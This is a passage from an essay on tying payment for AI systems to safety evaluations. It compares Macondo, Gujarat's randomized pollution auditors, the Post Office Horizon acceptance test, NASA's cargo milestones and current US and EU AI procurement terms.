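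The Macondo rig was on a day rate, so BP would have kept paying Transocean during any further testing. By industry practice, the well site leader has the final say on whether a well has passed, so the decision lay with an employee of BP, the company that was losing money. The case is therefore evidence of how people may read a safety test when delay is expensive, but it is not an example of a turnkey contract going wrong. On a turnkey contract, the contractor would have had the stronger reason to want a pass.

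Financial incentives can't explain everything that happened. If BP's witnesses are right, the bladder theory came from Transocean's side, whose day rate gave it no reason to hurry. The people judging the test also knew too little about it. Neither well site leader had calculated what pressures to expect, and Transocean did not train its crews to run or interpret the test. An AI buyer that chose a judge only for its independence could also end up with one that knows too little about the evaluation.

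### A safety bonus for 2010

Transocean paid its senior executives a safety bonus for the year of the blowout. Safety made up a quarter of each executive's target bonus, split equally between two measures, according to the company's letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Transocean, 2011).

One measure was the number of injuries and illnesses that needed more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one incident, the same as a cut that needed stitches. The rate for 2010 was 0.74, against a target of 0.73, which would have earned 95.2 percent of the target payment. The other measure gave each incident points for how serious it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The managers responsible for the rig where it happened assigned the points, and the company reviewed them. This score was better than its target and earned 134.8 percent.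 By the formula, executives had earned 115 percent of the target safety bonus in a year when 11 people died on one of the company's rigs.

The chief executive recommended paying nothing for the injury rate, and the board's pay committee agreed because of the deaths. It still paid for the severity score, so executives received 67.4 percent of the target safety bonus. The committee had been stricter after earlier deaths, paying nothing for safety in 2008 and no bonus of any kind in 2009. The chief executive's total bonus for 2010 was $374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). The safety part works out to about $140,000.

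Transocean also told its shareholders that, by these measures, 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, objected that the statistics ignored the 11 deaths. The formulas in Transocean's letter do count deaths, but averaging across more than 100 rigs can hide a disaster on one of them. After the press coverage, the executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

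A safety evaluation that averages over many situations has the same weakness. A model that makes fewer small errors than its target allows could pass despite one disastrous action. The contract can prevent this by listing failures that would each block payment, whatever the overall score. It should also bar the developer from judging how serious its own model's failures were.

### The auditors of Gujarat

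An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, provides unusually direct evidence on how to pay whoever judges a test. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they choose and pay. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could bar any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

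For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits, randomly assigned 233 to the new system for two years, and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the findings. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

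Back-checks at factories under the old system showed that 29 percent of audit reports were false passes, which put pollution below the legal limit when it was above. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false passes by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not just from a different choice of auditors.

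Average pollution from the factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate reports. In an AI contract, withholding payment would have to serve as the penalty.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they reinforce one another. For example, if a lenient report brings an auditor $300,000 of repeat business and a back-check has a 20 percent chance of exposing it, being caught must cost the auditor at least $1.5 million to make leniency unprofitable. If auditors are assigned at random, leniency brings no repeat business, and a much smaller penalty may be enough.

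The method should transfer to AI fairly well, because a second assessor can rerun part of an evaluation on the same version of a model. But the back-check would show only whether the first assessor ran and graded the test properly. If the test leaves out an important danger, both assessors will miss it. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer may be able to test an advanced AI model well.

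### Who could judge an AI milestone

A biased judge makes a payment gate more expensive. In the earlier example, careful safety work costs the developer $7 million and raises its chance of passing from 20 to 90 percent, so a $10 million payment is enough to make that work worthwhile. If a lenient judge also passes 30 percent of the models that should fail, those chances become 44 and 93 percent, and the payment has to rise to $14.3 million. A harsh judge who fails 30 percent of the models that should pass requires the same payment. A buyer should therefore avoid both kinds of judge.

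The table compares five possible judges.

| Judge | Who pays the judge | What the judge can examine | What the judge loses from a "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Everything | The payment |
| The buyer | The buyer | The product and the buyer's own logs | Time, although it keeps its money |
| An auditor hired by the developer | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | Possibly a client |
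| A government institute | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to | No fee, but possibly future cooperation |
| An expert both sides have agreed on | Both sides | Whatever the contract guarantees | Little, if the fee is fixed in advance |

The developer knows its model best, and its own test results are useful evidence. But it should not have the final say, because it would lose the payment by reporting a failure.

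A buyer that decides alone can reject a good model to avoid paying for it. It can also be too lenient. A bank that has announced a launch date loses money every week it waits, as BP did, and may accept an assistant it should reject. A deadline like the drillers' 24 hours, after which silence counts as acceptance, would make that mistake more likely.

Hired auditors are about to become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more bluntly as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and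 police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They could also start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to check against.

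This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where the audited company chose and paid its auditor. It is weaker in one respect, because the state set the pollution limits in Gujarat, while the accord refers to the companies' internal standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked the auditors by repeating a fifth of the readings.

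A hired auditor may also see confidential material that the developer won't let it publish. A buyer who had to pay based on the auditor's report would then be relying on a conclusion that the buyer couldn't fully check.

A government institute earns no fee from the developer, so it has less reason to be lenient. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that give it access to major new models before release. In May 2026 the Trump administration was expanding voluntary assessments of this kind, according to *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026). Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it.

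These arrangements depend on the developers' consent, and developers might be less willing to take part again if an institute is too harsh. The government can also have its own interests. Whitford adds that the Trump administration was using federal contracts to influence developers, which makes it a customer as well as a tester. Institutes that concentrate on the most advanced models are unlikely to have time to test one bank's customer-service assistant. A contract could use their results for the underlying model, but it should specify what happens if the institute doesn't test that version or doesn't publish its findings.

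In other commercial contracts, the two sides often settle technical disputes by naming an expert, or a body that will appoint one, and agreeing to accept the expert's decision. The expert may hope for more work from a large developer that signs many such contracts, so it is safer to let an outside body make the appointment. The White House accord has no such arrangement, and none of its four layers gives the buyer a role.

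### Dividing the work

The judging can be split between people or firms. In the earlier example, a bank would accept an assistant that made no more than 4 serious errors in 2,000 trial conversations. The bank and the integrator could agree on a list of testing firms and draw one at random. Each side would pay half of a fixed fee before the test began. A second firm would then regrade a random fifth of the conversations.

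The assistant made 11 serious errors on its first attempt, so the testing firm would have to hide at least 7 of them to report a pass. If it hid 7, the second firm would have about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one, since it has an 80 percent chance of missing each error and a 21 percent chance (0.8⁷) of missing all 7. The second firm should also write some test conversations of its own, because grading the old ones again would not reveal that the first firm had chosen easy ones.

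The agreed expert would be needed only if the two firms disagreed or a result had no clear explanation. For example, the integrator might blame several errors on a fault in the simulated banking system. The payment would stay on hold while the expert checked this explanation, which the integrator would have to support with evidence, such as a rerun with the fault repaired. BP's well site leaders accepted the bladder theory without such a check.

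The expert could also examine material that the developer refuses to show the buyer and report only whether it supports the test result. The buyer would have to trust the expert's word. The two sides can more easily agree on such an expert before the first test, when neither knows whether it will want a strict judge or a lenient one.

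## What happened when software was paid for on acceptance tests?

In 1999 the UK's Post Office agreed to pay for a new accounting system, Horizon, in stages that began with an acceptance test. The contract had a written pass mark, which the crew at Macondo lacked, and named an outside expert to settle disputes. Horizon failed the test in August, and the Post Office accepted it five weeks later with 13 faults still open. A public inquiry has since published the contract papers, which show almost clause by clause how the Post Office and its supplier relaxed the conditions for payment.

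### A turnkey contract for post offices

The supplier was ICL Pathway, a subsidiary of the Fujitsu-owned computer company ICL. Its original 1996 contract also covered a payment card for welfare benefits, and Pathway was to earn its money from charges for use. The project ran very late. In May 1999 a minister, Eagle (1999), told Parliament that the original plan had assumed every post office would be automated by the end of 1998, but that 204 had been automated so far.

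Later that month the government dropped the card, and the Post Office and Pathway agreed new terms. According to a July 1999 summary for Post Office managers, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the new payments followed the model of "turnkey" contracts for building and running a system. Unlike a turnkey driller, Pathway would collect money in stages. In *Letter and Heads of Agreement*, Baines (1999), the Post Office's commercial head for the project, sent colleagues the sums agreed in May. Pathway would receive £68 million on acceptance and £480 million in four equal progress payments, each depending on how many post offices had the system. The Post Office would keep back a quarter of each progress payment.

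| Post offices using Horizon | Earliest date | Payment after the 25 percent retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1 November 1999 | £90 million |
| 6,000 | 1 May 2000 | £90 million |
| 12,000 | 1 November 2000 | £90 million |
| The number needed to complete the roll-out | 1 March 2001 | £90 million |

The retained money came to £120 million. Pathway would get half of it in monthly instalments once the Post Office had approved the next version of the software, and the other half after three consecutive months of good service. The progress payments also depended on the acceptance test, because the national roll-out could not start without it, so in effect the whole £548 million was conditional on passing.

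### The pass mark

*Schedule A11*, the contract's section on acceptance, sets out the rules for passing in the copy held by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. A fault was of high severity if the system failed a criterion essential to the service, medium if the criterion was highly desirable, and low if it was desirable. Horizon would fail if it had any high-severity faults, more than 20 medium ones, or more than 10 medium ones under any one specification. The two sides also had to agree a timetable for repairing every remaining medium fault. The earlier contract had allowed only 10 medium faults in total, so the new terms relaxed the pass mark before the test was over.

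Pathway first judged how serious each fault was. If the Post Office disagreed, a named consultant would advise and then decide, and the two sides would share the fee equally. The Post Office could veto the consultant's decision on certain grounds, for example if the fault would seriously compromise its accounting systems or its ability to deal accurately with sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of its branches. If it vetoed a decision in Pathway's favour, it had to pay for the extra work and could recover the money only by winning an arbitration.

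Under the contract, if the system failed acceptance, Pathway would have up to three months to repair it at its own expense and would then resubmit it "in its entirety". After a second failure, the Post Office could end the contract. Pathway would also owe damages for up to 13 weeks of delay if its default kept the system from being accepted by 30 September 1999.

These terms match much of the advice that the Macondo investigators later gave about safety tests. The test was also realistic. Pathway ran Horizon for three months in about 300 working post offices, and in July the two sides agreed to rate each fault by the effect it would have if every post office were connected, according to minutes published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). A fault that was only a nuisance in 300 branches could therefore still count as serious.

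### Incident 376

Each branch produced a weekly cash account. Horizon sent the Post Office this account and the individual transactions behind it, so the Post Office could add up the transactions and check the totals against the account. Sometimes they did not match, because transactions were missing from one side or the other. Post Office staff recorded the problem on 19 July 1999 as acceptance incident 376.

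They described it as very significant, and warned on the form that a sub-postmaster might be asked to pay for an error the system had caused. They also noted that they had not logged every case, because they had too few people to check each mismatch. The Post Office rated the incident high. Somebody at Pathway accepted that the problem existed but disputed the rating.

Anthony Oppenheim, formerly Pathway's commercial and finance director, agreed at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's hearing of 26 October 2022 that the fault was a "show stopper" and said that Pathway had come to accept the high rating. He said the two sides often argued over severity because Pathway naturally preferred a lower rating. A low-severity fault could wait for the next release, while a high-severity one stopped everything. The contract's definitions only moved this argument from whether the system had passed to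 whether a criterion was "essential" or "highly desirable".

### Accepted with 13 faults open

On 20 August the two companies agreed in writing that Horizon had not passed. They also agreed to narrow the second test. Pathway would resubmit only certain parts of the system, and the Post Office could raise only certain kinds of fault. The original contract had required a complete resubmission after a failure. The parties aimed to finish by 24 September, six days before Pathway's liability for late acceptance could begin.

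In the signed agreement of 24 September, the parties agreed that acceptance of Horizon "shall be deemed to have been achieved" on that date, and the Post Office authorised the national roll-out. The agreement, which is in the law firm Slaughter and May's *Bundle of documents relating to second supplement agreement* (1999), does not record that Horizon had passed the second test.

Thirteen acceptance incidents were still open, in addition to low-severity faults. They included counters that needed restarting, poor helpdesk performance, and incident 376. The original standard allowed up to 20 medium-severity faults but no high-severity ones. The agreement lists the incidents under a heading that covers both grades, without giving each one's grade. If 376 was still rated high, Horizon failed by the original standard. If the parties had downgraded it, the result depended on that decision.

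Pathway's duty to repair the faults also weakened. It only had to use "reasonable endeavours", even where a repair plan appeared to contain a firm promise. If it missed a deadline, it had to keep trying at its own expense, whereas under the original rules it would have gone unpaid until the repairs worked.

In return, Pathway would pay for the Post Office to check the accounts while they were in doubt. The Post Office would rebuild every branch's cash account each week and report any mismatch to Pathway, at a charge of £228,000 plus £229 for each mismatch. The checks would continue until Pathway had installed new software to catch such errors and that software had missed none for four weeks in a row. Making the seller pay for extra inspection of a doubtful product is sensible, and an AI buyer could do the same.

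However, the check compared an account with the transactions that Horizon had recorded, so it could reveal only a mismatch between the two, not a transaction that was wrong in both.

Pathway also agreed to cover losses that the Post Office suffered because the new software was not yet in place. The contract's overall limit on liability applied to this indemnity, which excluded losses that the weekly check would have prevented if the Post Office had carried it out properly. Another clause required Pathway to help satisfy the Post Office's auditors, so that incident 376 would not lead them to qualify its accounts. The agreement's main text has no equivalent protection for a sub-postmaster whose account was wrong.

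### Checkpoints that didn't stop the roll-out

The September agreement replaced the single gate with later checkpoints. By 24 November Pathway had to show that the counters were stable, the helpdesk was answering calls properly, and no more than 0.6 percent of cash accounts contained a mismatch. It had to install the new accounting software by 14 January 2000 and keep mismatches within the same limit until then. If it missed any of these targets, the Post Office could postpone the next stage of the roll-out, due to begin on 24 January.

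With 1,800 branches each producing an account every week, the 0.6 percent limit allowed about 11 faulty accounts a week. At the planned total of 18,527 branches, the same rate would mean about 111 a week, or nearly 5,800 a year. Each faulty account meant that Horizon's two records of the same week's business disagreed, though this did not necessarily create a false shortage in the branch.

The timetable also weakened the checkpoints, because Pathway could qualify for its largest payment yet before the first one, and failing that checkpoint could delay only later payments. Under the revised plan, 1,802 post offices would have Horizon by early November, about two weeks before the checkpoint, and installation would then pause until late January. The first £90 million fell due at 1,800 post offices. Even if Pathway reached only 1,600 by 13 November, it would qualify for £80 million, with the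 other £10 million added to the next payment.

Pathway missed at least one of the November targets, as both companies acknowledged in the *Third Supplemental Agreement between POL and ICL* (2000; Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry copy), signed on 19 January. The Post Office agreed not to postpone the roll-out. The parties also rewrote the January target for mismatches five days after its deadline, moving the start of the period it covered from 3 October to 2 December. Mismatches would no longer count if the Post Office agreed that certain new controls, due within days, would have prevented them.

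They also relaxed the rules for the helpdesk. In September, Pathway had promised that people skilled in cash accounts would handle every call about them on first contact. In January, it promised instead that ordinary staff would answer these calls and pass difficult ones to an expert, immediately in at least 95 percent of cases. Pathway also had to use reasonable endeavours to give adequate advice, but owed no fixed damages if it did not.

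Some of these changes were defensible. An error caused by a control that is about to be replaced is weaker evidence of how the system will perform next month, and Pathway accepted new duties to prevent several known causes of mismatches. Still, the companies had changed the conditions in August, September and January, and each time the work went ahead.

### Why neither side wanted to stop

The contract gave Pathway obvious reasons to want acceptance. Acceptance would release £68 million, make the first progress payment possible, end the threat of damages for lateness, and remove the risk that a second failure would let the Post Office leave the contract.

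The Post Office also needed acceptance. The government planned to start paying benefits directly into bank accounts from 2003, and according to the July summary, about a third of the Post Office's existing business was at risk. Oppenheim testified that this left the Post Office a few years to automate its branches and win other work. If the Post Office was even partly at fault for a delay, Pathway could claim its stage payments as if the delay hadn't happened. To end the contract without proving a default, the Post Office would have to compensate Pathway for its unrecovered costs and lost profits.

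The papers prove that the companies changed the acceptance test when it was about to block the system, but only suggest why. They don't show that anyone accepted a system they believed was unfit to save money, and Oppenheim thought the Post Office staff he dealt with had been "measured and careful". He pointed out that the roll-out had slipped by at least three months while Pathway worked on the faults. The change also has a practical defence, because some faults appear only in live use and a buyer that insists on a perfect system may never get one.

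That defence would be stronger if the Post Office had kept a real power to stop. One aim of the *Horizon Plan for Acceptance During the ICL Pathway Operational Trial* (Kerr, 1999) was to avoid diluting the buyers' right to terminate after a failure. By the end of September the Post Office had exchanged that right for a right to postpone, which it chose not to use in January.

### The people who were not in the contract

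Sub-postmasters generally had to make good any shortage in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often treated the figure as proof of error or theft. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortages in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) covers compensation and the effects on these people. At least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal.

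Compensation was still unsettled 26 years after acceptance. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) reproduces the inquiry's recommendation that the government and the Post Office jointly explain in public what "full and fair" redress means. The inquiry wanted claimants to receive as much as they would have won in a civil court.

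It is hard to know how much of this a stricter acceptance process would have prevented. A stricter process would have delayed Horizon and probably led to more repairs before most branches received it. But formal acceptance covered only the first release, and the Post Office used later versions for many years. The Post Office also chose to prosecute people based on Horizon's figures, which the acceptance process did not require. Oppenheim told the inquiry that, before any prosecution, somebody should have examined in detail what had gone wrong.

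The warning on the form for incident 376 shows that the buyer's own staff had identified both the fault and the people it could hurt two months before acceptance. One ground for the Post Office's veto concerned accurate dealings with sub-postmasters. But the Post Office could decide not to use its veto, and the sub-postmasters had no say in whether to relax the test.

An AI buyer and developer could do the same if most of the harm would fall on the buyer's customers or on strangers. Requiring both sides to sign any change to the pass mark would not protect those people, because both sides may want the change. A contract could require the consent of someone who would lose by the change, such as an insurer that covers claims from the public. That party would need its own right to enforce the clause, or the buyer and developer could agree to remove it.

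### A milestone that ended a contract

At the Post Office, the two sides avoided a confrontation over acceptance. A dispute between an insurer and IBM shows the opposite danger. In 2015 CIS General Insurance, then owned by the Co-op, hired IBM to supply a new IT system for about £50 million and run it for ten years for about £125 million. IBM intended to use a subcontractor's software developed for the American market, but adapting it for Britain took much longer than planned.

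In 2017, with the project badly behind, IBM invoiced CIS about £2.9 million for the AG5 milestone, which concerned payment for software licences. CIS disputed the invoice and didn't pay, and IBM responded by ending the whole contract. The invoice was for less than 2 percent of the contract's value, so the nonpayment may not have been IBM's only reason to leave a late and difficult project.

In *CIS General Insurance v IBM* (2021), the High Court held that CIS had been entitled to dispute the invoice, so IBM had no right to terminate over it and broke the contract by doing so. The judge awarded CIS about £15.9 million for the costs of delay, then deducted the £2.9 million CIS had withheld on the invoice, which left about £13 million. In 2022 the Court of Appeal allowed CIS to also recover money it had wasted on the failed project, which raised the award to roughly £80 million, near the contract's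 limit on IBM's liability.

The judgment is partly reassuring for a buyer that plans to withhold payment after a failed safety evaluation, because a buyer with a contractual right to dispute an invoice can use it without giving the seller grounds to end the contract. But CIS needed years of litigation to establish this, and it never got the system. A contract can reduce these risks by stating how the buyer must dispute a milestone, how soon an expert must decide, and what each side must keep doing in the meantime. The buyer could also put the disputed sum in escrow, as operators do under some offshore turnkey contracts. The seller would then know the money was there, and the buyer would gain nothing by prolonging the dispute.

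### Milestones that NASA enforced

NASA's commercial cargo programme is a more encouraging case. In 2006 NASA agreed to help two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, develop rockets and spacecraft to carry supplies to the International Space Station. It promised up to $278 million to SpaceX and $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler. It would pay fixed amounts as each company completed milestones, which included design reviews, hardware tests, proof of private funding and demonstration flights. If a step cost more than expected, the company had to cover the difference.

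Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money and missed a financing milestone. In October 2007 NASA ended the agreement, having paid about $32 million for the milestones the company had completed. NASA then held a new competition for the unspent money and in early 2008 chose Orbital Sciences, promising it $170 million.

SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in September 2013, both years late. The savings still appear to have been large. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost nearly $4 billion by its traditional methods, or about $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent roughly $300 million. The difference reflects how the company worked as much as how NASA paid, so the savings can't all be credited to milestone payments.

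NASA did not keep strictly to its original terms either. When the programme was running late, it added $118 million to each of the two surviving agreements, mostly in return for extra tests to reduce the risk of failure. The Post Office also renegotiated, but it accepted less testing.

The agency could also refuse payment more easily than the Post Office could. It had two suppliers and could replace one without abandoning the programme. Russian, European and Japanese spacecraft could carry cargo in the meantime, and a final Space Shuttle flight restocked the station in 2011. The Post Office had one supplier, was replacing paper accounts in thousands of branches, and feared losing a third of its business if it waited.

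The size of the payments mattered as well. SpaceX's original $278 million was spread over 22 milestones, an average of less than $13 million each, so NASA could withhold one payment without immediately ruining the company. At the Post Office, the first two payments alone came to £158 million. Missing a milestone with that much money attached threatens the whole project, so both sides have a strong reason to agree that the seller has met it even when it hasn't.

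The companies also had more to gain than the milestone payments. In December 2008 NASA ordered 12 supply flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and 8 from Orbital for $1.9 billion. These contracts gave each company a reason to build something that would keep working and to spend its own money developing it. Drilling contractors that hope for repeat business have a similar motive. An AI buyer with one small contract can't offer a reward this large, but a government or a group of large customers might.

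Like the agreed depth of a well, most of NASA's milestones were easy to verify. A spacecraft either reached the station or it didn't. But a successful demonstration could not show how often the rockets would fail. Orbital and SpaceX had both passed every milestone in the development programme before Orbital's rocket exploded just after launch on a supply mission in October 2014 and SpaceX's Falcon 9 broke apart on another in June 2015. The accidents destroyed cargo but killed nobody, and both companies resumed supply flights after changing their rockets.

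## What do buyers and funders of AI tie their money to now?

No public contract seems to pay an AI developer only after its model has passed a safety evaluation. The US government does now buy AI on terms that would let it withhold money when a developer misses a milestone. NASA did this with one company and still got two working spacecraft from others. Investors have promised AI developers far larger sums, with their own conditions.

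### The Pentagon's prototypes

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI to develop prototypes of military AI, and in July it signed similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through the news site's lawsuit against the government. The companies agreed to build tools for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

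Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, which the Pentagon will reach only if it takes up all its options, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. It initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1 percent of the ceiling, according to an award notice reproduced in HigherGov's database record *HQ08832590012*. HigherGov's records *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590013* show the same amount for Anthropic and Google. By 31 March 2026, the recorded value of OpenAI's agreement had risen by one dollar.

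The options give the Pentagon some of the power of a payment gate. If a prototype disappoints, the Pentagon can decline to order more, much as an operator can hire a different rig for its next well. However, the developer doesn't know in advance what result will earn the next order.

The Pentagon could have written a stricter condition, because these are "other transaction agreements", for which its officials write their own terms instead of using the standard federal ones. The US government's spending watchdog found that this flexibility may attract companies that would otherwise avoid military work, but could also weaken oversight of costs (GAO, 2025).

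The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are "fixed amount", according to their award notices, so the price doesn't rise with the developer's costs. *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*, a model contract of the same legal type from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sets a fixed payment for each milestone the company accomplishes. The four AI agreements may therefore also pay by milestone, but the Pentagon has not made their payment schedules public, and it heavily redacted many of the papers it gave The Intercept.

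The companies have to provide the Pentagon with prototypes, briefings on how their models perform, feedback on its plans for AI, and simulated exercises with its staff. They also have to forecast the risks of models they expect to build soon. The Pentagon is therefore buying safety information as a service from the developers themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors would serve the public better.

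The US Department of Energy has published terms that come closer to a gate, for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American research with AI. *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* makes money for later milestones depend on the department's approval that the work has met the completion criteria, and on whether funds are available. A revised version, *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, refers to a schedule of "payable milestones". An official who wanted a safety gate could add a passed safety evaluation to the completion criteria without inventing a new kind of contract.

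### A clause for the whole federal government

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy goods and services. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that would have let agencies run automated tests on the working system at any time. They could have used their own questions and kept the questions and methods secret. The tests could have covered bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose.

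This is a good way to test, because the questions stay secret and the tests cover the version that people rely on. The draft also required the supplier to give notice within seven days of finding that a change had weakened the system's safeguards.

The financial consequences were weaker. If the system performed badly, the agency could suspend its use until the supplier fixed the problem. When an agency pays by use, suspension also stops payment, so the right works somewhat like a payment condition that the buyer can invoke at any time. But if the agency has paid for a year in advance, the supplier keeps the fee, because the draft did not provide for a refund.

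The only charge the draft explicitly included was for "reasonable decommissioning costs", the cost of removing the system. A supplier would owe these costs if the agency ended the contract because the system violated the "Unbiased AI Principles", which require it to be truthful and politically neutral. The government could test the system for safety, but a supplier would not owe these costs if its system failed only on safety.

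Suppliers objected strongly to the March draft, and GSA published a revised version on 17 June. It applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and only when they process government data. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two versions. GSA kept the unannounced tests but must now disclose its methods if it penalises a supplier for bias. The neutrality duty became stricter, because suppliers must "ensure" compliance, whereas the draft asked only for commercial efforts.

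Suppliers gained protection from decommissioning costs, which they would owe only if they failed to fix the fault after a written warning, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contracting officer would also cap these costs in advance at a percentage of the contract's value.

With a 5 percent cap on a $10 million contract, the supplier would owe at most $500,000. If careful work lowers the chance of owing that amount from 80 to 10 percent, it saves the supplier $350,000 on average, so the charge alone would not justify spending more than that on care. Losing the rest of the contract would hurt the supplier more, but the agency would have to be willing to remove a tool its staff depend on, after giving the supplier a free second chance.

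The clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 3 August 2026. Pullin and colleagues expect GSA to add it to existing contracts through a general update.

### Europe's model clauses

European public bodies buying AI can use voluntary model clauses, which a group of public buyers developed with the European Commission's support. A comparison published by the Oregon State Bar describes two versions, one for "high-risk" systems, which may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a lighter one for other systems.

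Under the high-risk version, the system must go through a conformity assessment before delivery, a formal check that it meets the requirements. The assessment covers the supplier's quality management, the technical documentation, and whether the design and development match that documentation. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, and the buyer may audit the supplier's compliance at any time during the contract. The lighter version has no separate conformity assessment.

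None of the 21 articles in the high-risk version deals with when the buyer pays. A city that used them in a contract with payment on delivery would in effect pay only after the assessment. That is probably the closest any of these public documents comes to making payment depend on a safety check, but the assessment mainly covers how the supplier built and documented the system, while a payment gate would need evaluations of how the system behaves. The clauses do require testing and stated measures of accuracy, so a buyer could add its own threshold.

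### Amazon's $35 billion

Investors can also make their money conditional, and they have far more of it to offer. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by 31 March and the other $35 billion later. GeekWire used Amazon's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to explain what would make the $35 billion due.

Amazon could buy its remaining OpenAI shares whenever it liked, but two events would force it to. One was OpenAI deciding to list its shares on the stock market. The other was a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon would have five business days to pay. The companies redacted the definition of that event. Press reports suggested that it might be the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that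 the company was no longer making deals that stop when AGI arrives.

Amazon's obligation would have lapsed if neither event had occurred by the end of 2028, or if the two companies' collaboration agreement had ended. On the day of the investment, OpenAI agreed to expand its purchases from Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, so Amazon was investing in a company that was also becoming one of its largest customers.

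Amazon has since paid in full. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. The Financial Times reported that neither condition had been met, though outsiders can't check whether the secret event occurred because they don't know what it was. The newspaper also reported that Amazon agreed to pay after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI with computing. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of that report, puts Amazon's stake at about 5 percent.

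Amazon did nothing improper by paying early, since the contract allowed it. But the case shows that a condition does little to restrain a payer that wants the deal to go ahead. The Post Office relaxed its acceptance test because it needed Horizon, and Amazon had cloud services and its own AI chips to sell. A safety condition would be just as weak if the investor alone could waive it.

### What a failed safety test would cost

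The table sets the five arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | What makes the money due | What the seller loses if the system fails a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototypes | Not public, though the amount is fixed | Not public, apart from the chance of further orders |
| Energy Department sample | Approval that the work met its milestone criteria | Funding for the next stage, if safety is one of the criteria |
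| GSA's June proposal | Whatever each contract provides | Capped removal costs, but only for a lack of truthfulness or neutrality |
| EU high-risk clauses | Whatever the rest of the contract provides | The right to deliver, if the fault prevents a successful conformity assessment |
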